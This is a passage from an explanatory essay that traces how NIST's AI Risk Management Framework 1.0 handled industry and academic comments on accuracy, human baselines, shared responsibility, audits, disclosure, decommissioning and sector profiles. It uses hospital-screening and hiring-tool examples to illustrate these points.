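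A better metric can also mislead if it is measured on the wrong group. If the hospital tested Model B in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the condition, and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 82% of the people it flagged would have it, compared with about 15% in the general population.

NIST kept the word "accuracy" in AI RMF 1.0 but qualified it further. It used an ISO/IEC definition, closeness to the true value, that it had already introduced in the second draft. The final text adds that test sets should be realistic and represent expected use, and that organizations may report results separately for different groups. NIST also made validity part of the first characteristic, defining it as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. Model A would not meet that standard. The phrase "predictive accuracy" appears in the discussion of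 trade-offs, and accuracy is not listed by name under Measure. NIST addressed much of the problem C_TEC had identified but did not adopt the name C_TEC proposed.

C_TEC also asked NIST to state that organizations should evaluate each model's risk on its own. In the same letter, C_TEC observed that AI components usually work alongside other components to produce a decision, which is a good reason to evaluate the combined system too. NIST wants accuracy measures to account for how people and AI work together. In the screening example, Model B helps patients only if staff follow up on its alerts.

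### Comparing AI with people

How well an AI system has to perform depends partly on what it would replace. In *Request for Information, National Institute of Standards and Technology* (September 2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) recommended a "human-baseline approach", which would judge AI against the human process it replaces or assists rather than against "vague AI-related risks without meaningful context". C_TEC thought that leaving out this comparison could limit the adoption of AI.

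ITI made the same request, again in very similar language, but explained it more fully. It argued that manual processes are also full of risk and bias, and that many of the harms people fear from AI have already appeared in legal cases about human decisions. A company that looks only at a new system's errors may keep an older process that makes more errors.

NIST did not list a human baseline among the measurement challenges in the second draft, but added it in AI RMF 1.0, writing that managing the risks of systems meant to augment or replace human activity "requires some form of baseline metrics for comparison". Of the late additions to the text, this one most closely matches a Chamber request, though it could equally be credited to ITI.

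NIST lists the human baseline as a challenge, saying that comparison is hard to systematize because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform tasks differently. It did not go as far as the two groups wanted, since it does not say that an AI system is acceptable once it does better than the people it replaces.

That caution is justified. If nurses using the old method found 70 of the 100 cases and wrongly flagged 200 healthy people, Model B would find 20 more cases but raise 295 more false alarms. The comparison would help the hospital, but it would still have to decide whether finding those cases justified the extra false alarms. A poor baseline can also make the standard too low. Hiring software that discriminates less than a biased manager may still break the law, and a flaw in one widely used model can affect far more people than one manager's bias.

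The comparison should also include people using the AI, since many systems assist staff without replacing them. NIST notes in an appendix that AI can, under some conditions, amplify human biases and lead to more biased decisions than the person or the AI would make alone. It adds that under other conditions the two complement each other and perform better together. A hospital that tested Model B and its nurses separately could miss both effects.

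## Who should manage and check AI risk

The hospital in the screening example could test its model because it had the patients, the staff and the results. When an organization builds on AI bought from another company, no single party has everything needed for such a test. The Chamber wanted NIST to say who is responsible in these cases, and it also had views on who should check the work.

### Developers, deployers and users

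In April 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to acknowledge explicitly that managing AI risk is "a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, and users". A developer makes an AI system, a deployer puts it into service and a user works with it. The Chamber wanted the planned companion guide to give examples of what each would do. In September it asked for the explicit statement again, in almost the same words.

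By then, NIST had moved partway toward the Chamber's position. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), NIST had added clearer explanations of the framework's audience and of people's roles in managing risk. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST writes that everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle shares responsibility for making it trustworthy and fit for purpose, and for deciding whether AI is the right tool. This is close to the statement the Chamber wanted.

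Another proposal in the April letter does not fit easily with shared responsibility. C_TEC wanted NIST to write that a user who turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system is the one who must meet the requirements for such systems, but NIST did not add this. A general-purpose tool might be a language model that can summarize contracts, write code or answer customers. NIST's voluntary framework had no requirements for high-risk systems, so C_TEC probably had legislation such as the draft EU AI Act in mind. Adding the sentence would have committed NIST to a position on how lawmakers should divide legal duties, and C_TEC had told NIST in the same letter not to make policy judgments.

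### A hiring tool built on a bought-in model

Suppose a retailer pays for access to a general-purpose language model and builds a tool on it that scores job applications. Recruiters then interview the people with the highest scores. The retailer is a user of the model, but it is also the developer and deployer of the hiring tool.

| Party | What it can know | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, general test results, what each update changed | The model, its documentation, the terms of use |
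| Retailer | The jobs, the applicants, who gets an interview | The instructions to the model, the passing score, whether to use the tool |
| Recruiters | Individual cases where a score looks wrong | Whether to follow a score or question it |
| Applicants | Their own record and the outcome | Very little, unless the retailer lets them appeal |

Suppose the developer updates the model, and the share of applicants over 50 who get an interview falls from 30% to 18%, while the share for younger applicants stays the same. The retailer will notice if it tracks results by age, and it can stop using the tool that day. The two companies have to exchange information to find the cause, because the retailer can't see what changed inside the model, and the developer knows what it changed but never sees the applicants.

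NIST says developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and deployers may not realize that their use carries risks the developer did not foresee. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not reveal its methods. NIST says every party should manage the risk in whatever it develops, deploys or uses.

The Chamber's proposal is about right for the retailer, because the retailer chose to use AI for hiring and can turn it off. But a rule that covers only the retailer gives the developer little reason to help. The Center for Inclusive Change, commenting on the second draft, listed tasks that continue after a sale, such as training the buyer's staff, watching for drift in the algorithm and notifying buyers of updates. If the retailer had been notified of the update, it would have known when to test its tool again.

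*Manage*, the part of NIST's Playbook on that function, similarly suggests telling the organizations and people who will use a system about its remaining risks, known limitations and the conditions for operating it safely. This is the closest NIST came to the examples C_TEC had requested. Much of the Playbook's other advice on roles is about dividing work within one organization, for instance between the board, senior managers and testers.

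### Planning for uses the developer did not intend

In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers asked more of developers. They objected to NIST's references to a system's "intended use" in the singular, and argued that considering only one intended use of a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 could miss many of its benefits and risks.

They wanted organizations to list uses beyond the intended one that customers might plausibly attempt, and ways someone could misuse the system. An organization would revisit the list at major milestones or at least once a year. If customers might put the system to a more sensitive use than intended, the organization should consider assessing that use too. By the time of deployment, it should also report risk factors, including possible harms to people outside the organization.

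The researchers divided AI systems into a few large general-purpose platforms, narrower products built on those platforms, and many small stand-alone systems. They thought the large platforms could substantially affect society as a whole, partly because one bias could reach many people. If hundreds of employers built hiring tools on the same model, for example, the same applicants might be rejected by all of them. No single employer could see that pattern, which is a good reason not to leave high-risk uses entirely to the user.

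A developer can't test every possible use, but the researchers limited their request to reasonably foreseeable ones. Hiring is an easily foreseeable use of a language model. The developer could test how the model scores similar résumés from different groups, publish the results and forbid uses it considers too risky. The retailer would still be responsible for testing its own tool, and the researchers addressed deployers as well as developers. Their position fits the Chamber's general statement about shared responsibility but conflicts with its proposal on general-purpose tools.

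NIST took up some of these suggestions. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the first Map subcategory covers "potentially beneficial uses" as well as intended purposes, and NIST says the Map function can help organizations anticipate risks beyond the intended use. NIST also added "abuse or misuse" to a passage on security where the researchers had proposed nearly the same words. It did not adopt their three groups or set separate expectations for developers of general-purpose models.

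### Internal and external audits

In April, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to state that companies may audit their own AI systems and that "auditing" does not necessarily mean an external audit. It said audits vary in quality because consensus technical standards were still being developed. In September, it gave a similar reason when it asked NIST to replace "auditing" in the Playbook with a term such as "assessment".

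The point about standards is fair, because an auditor normally checks something against agreed criteria, and without them two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the retailer's tool. "Assessment" implies less than "audit" and may be the more accurate word. Immature standards are a reason to be careful with the result of any audit, but they weaken internal audits just as much as external ones, so they don't justify preferring a company's own staff.

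In its comments on the initial draft, CalypsoAI, which sold AI testing, called independent testing a crucial step missing from the framework. It also complained that algorithms developed in-house lack consistent and easily understood measures of performance. CalypsoAI stood to gain from more outside testing, while many of the Chamber's members would have had to pay for it.

A better argument for independence is that people who chose or built a system have a reason to conclude that it works. NIST makes this argument when it says that independent review can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or independent assessors. The retailer could therefore rely on its own analysts, as long as they had not built the tool. The Chamber got the substance of its request on internal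 audits, though not the explicit sentence it had asked for.

NIST also changed some of the wording. A comparison chart from the software association BSA quotes the initial draft, in which the first Govern category covered policies for the "auditing of AI systems". In AI RMF 1.0, that category refers to mapping, measuring and managing risks. The Playbook question that C_TEC had criticized also changed, and the corresponding question in NIST's *Govern* is whether anyone has "reviewed" the system for compliance. NIST still suggests that organizations set a schedule for audits, and it asks whether independent third parties can audit a system.

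C_TEC also complained that NIST had listed "evaluators" under both design and deployment, which left it unclear whether the developer or the deployer should evaluate a design. *Appendix A* of AI RMF 1.0, which describes the roles, still lists evaluators under both, and also under operation. This is a sensible description of the work, because someone should test a system at each stage, but a retailer using a model would still have to agree with the model's developer on who does which test.

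### Limits on disclosure

The retailer and any outside assessor depend on what the model's developer chooses to reveal. In April C_TEC asked NIST to consider privacy, security and intellectual property, warning that disclosure could lead to breaches or let outsiders corrupt an algorithm. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce added staffing, cost, innovation and competitiveness to these concerns, and wanted companies to disclose only what helps people understand an application's purpose and impact.

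NIST accepted much of this. C_TEC had written that efforts to make AI more transparent and accountable should take into account the staff and money they require from the organization. AI RMF 1.0 has nearly the same sentence, but NIST mentions proprietary information instead of innovation and competitiveness.

Another sentence matches even more closely. Both texts encourage developers to test different transparency tools "in cooperation with AI deployers" and give the same purpose in the same words. One such tool is a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The match is too close to be chance. NIST may have taken the sentence from the letter, or, as with the shared sentence in the concept paper, both may have a common source.

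C_TEC also worried that some of the records in the Playbook might not be suitable for publication. This was partly a misreading, since NIST had suggested that organizations document their policies, which they can do privately.

How much these limits matter depends on what a company withholds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), commenting on a later draft NIST standard for documentation, recommended leaving out the types of algorithms used, the size of the model and its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). The retailer could do without all three, because none would help it judge whether the tool treats older applicants fairly. It would need test results for different groups, a list of known weaknesses and some description of the training data. If the developer withheld those too, the retailer would be responsible for risks it could not examine. The Chamber's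 proposal on general-purpose tools would be easier to defend if it also required developers to share this information.

NIST tries to accommodate both sides in the Playbook. It suggests that organizations set policies on learning about a supplier's training data, algorithms and limitations, and that they test suppliers' systems in ways that do not expose proprietary algorithms.

### Switching off and retiring a system

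If the retailer found its tool was unfair, it might have to turn the tool off at short notice. C_TEC supported deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and wanted companies to have a contingency plan for doing so. Under Manage 2.4, organizations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" such systems and assign responsibility for doing so. The subcategory does not mention a contingency plan, but in the Playbook NIST suggests backup systems and regular reviews of business continuity plans. NIST released that part of the Playbook after both of the Chamber's 2022 letters. As a backup, the retailer might have recruiters read every application, which works only if it still employs enough of them.

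C_TEC asked NIST to add a decommissioning stage to the life-cycle diagram and to provide baseline recommendations for retiring AI systems permanently. NIST did not add the stage, but Govern 1.7 covers procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. In the Playbook, NIST suggests considering other systems that depend on the old one, data retention rules, and possible legal investigations. It also suggests deciding where to store retired models and for how long.

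That advice would matter if a rejected applicant sued the retailer a year after it had dropped the tool. The retailer would need the old scores and, ideally, the version of the model that produced them. The model's developer might be the only one that still had that version, so the retailer's contract would have to cover access to it.

### Suppliers, small firms and executives

In September C_TEC asked for more guidance on risks from suppliers. NIST's second draft already covered these risks, and the UC Berkeley researchers praised it for addressing them under every function. In AI RMF 1.0, the category Govern 6 covers third-party software, data and other supply chain issues, including contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems. Under Manage 3, organizations monitor what they get from suppliers, including pre-trained models. The Playbook lists sparse documentation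 and an irregular release schedule as possible signs of risk.

C_TEC also wanted NIST to address the limits of smaller companies and explain how they could phase in the framework. NIST had acknowledged in the initial draft that smaller companies face different challenges, and AI RMF 1.0 says much the same. It adds that most organizations would begin with the Govern function and then move to Map.

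The Playbook is a little more specific. NIST recognizes that a small organization may be unable to have separate teams for development, risk management and auditing. One alternative it offers is for experts with enough authority to question important decisions. This is useful, but it is not the phased plan that C_TEC requested. In its *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023), NIST planned case studies with information on the resources and time that organizations needed, which could help a small firm decide where to start.

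C_TEC thought the Playbook was written for technologists and wanted other versions, particularly one for lawyers and senior executives. NIST has kept a single Playbook arranged by function, but it includes advice for executives. Under Govern 2.3, they take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. They can, for example, declare how much risk the organization will accept and set up a board committee to oversee it.

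### Profiles for particular uses

A profile could give the retailer more specific help than the general framework. In September 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to work on profiles for hiring, lending and credit, health benefits, public health services and synthetic drug development. It wanted examples for companies that build their own models and for those that use a vendor's. It also pointed out that AI that makes decisions carries different risks from AI that supports a person's decision. For instance, the retailer's tool would become riskier if it rejected applicants without a recruiter's review.

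In the same letter, C_TEC predicted that large language models and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modeled on the brain, would need repeated updates and "more catered risk profiles". The prediction about language models was a good one, and it came two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NIST issued its generative AI profile in July 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order had directed the agency to produce such guidance, so the Chamber's letter was probably not the main reason for the profile.

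NIST calls the document a "cross-sectoral profile", meaning it deals with a technology many industries use. It covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including bias and problems with components from suppliers. The retailer could use it to question the model's developer, but would have to work out for itself how to apply it to job applicants.

Several of the Berkeley researchers published their own profile for general-purpose AI in 2023. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of an AI profile for its Cybersecurity Framework. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. It could help the retailer protect applicants' data, but a secure hiring tool can still score applicants unfairly.
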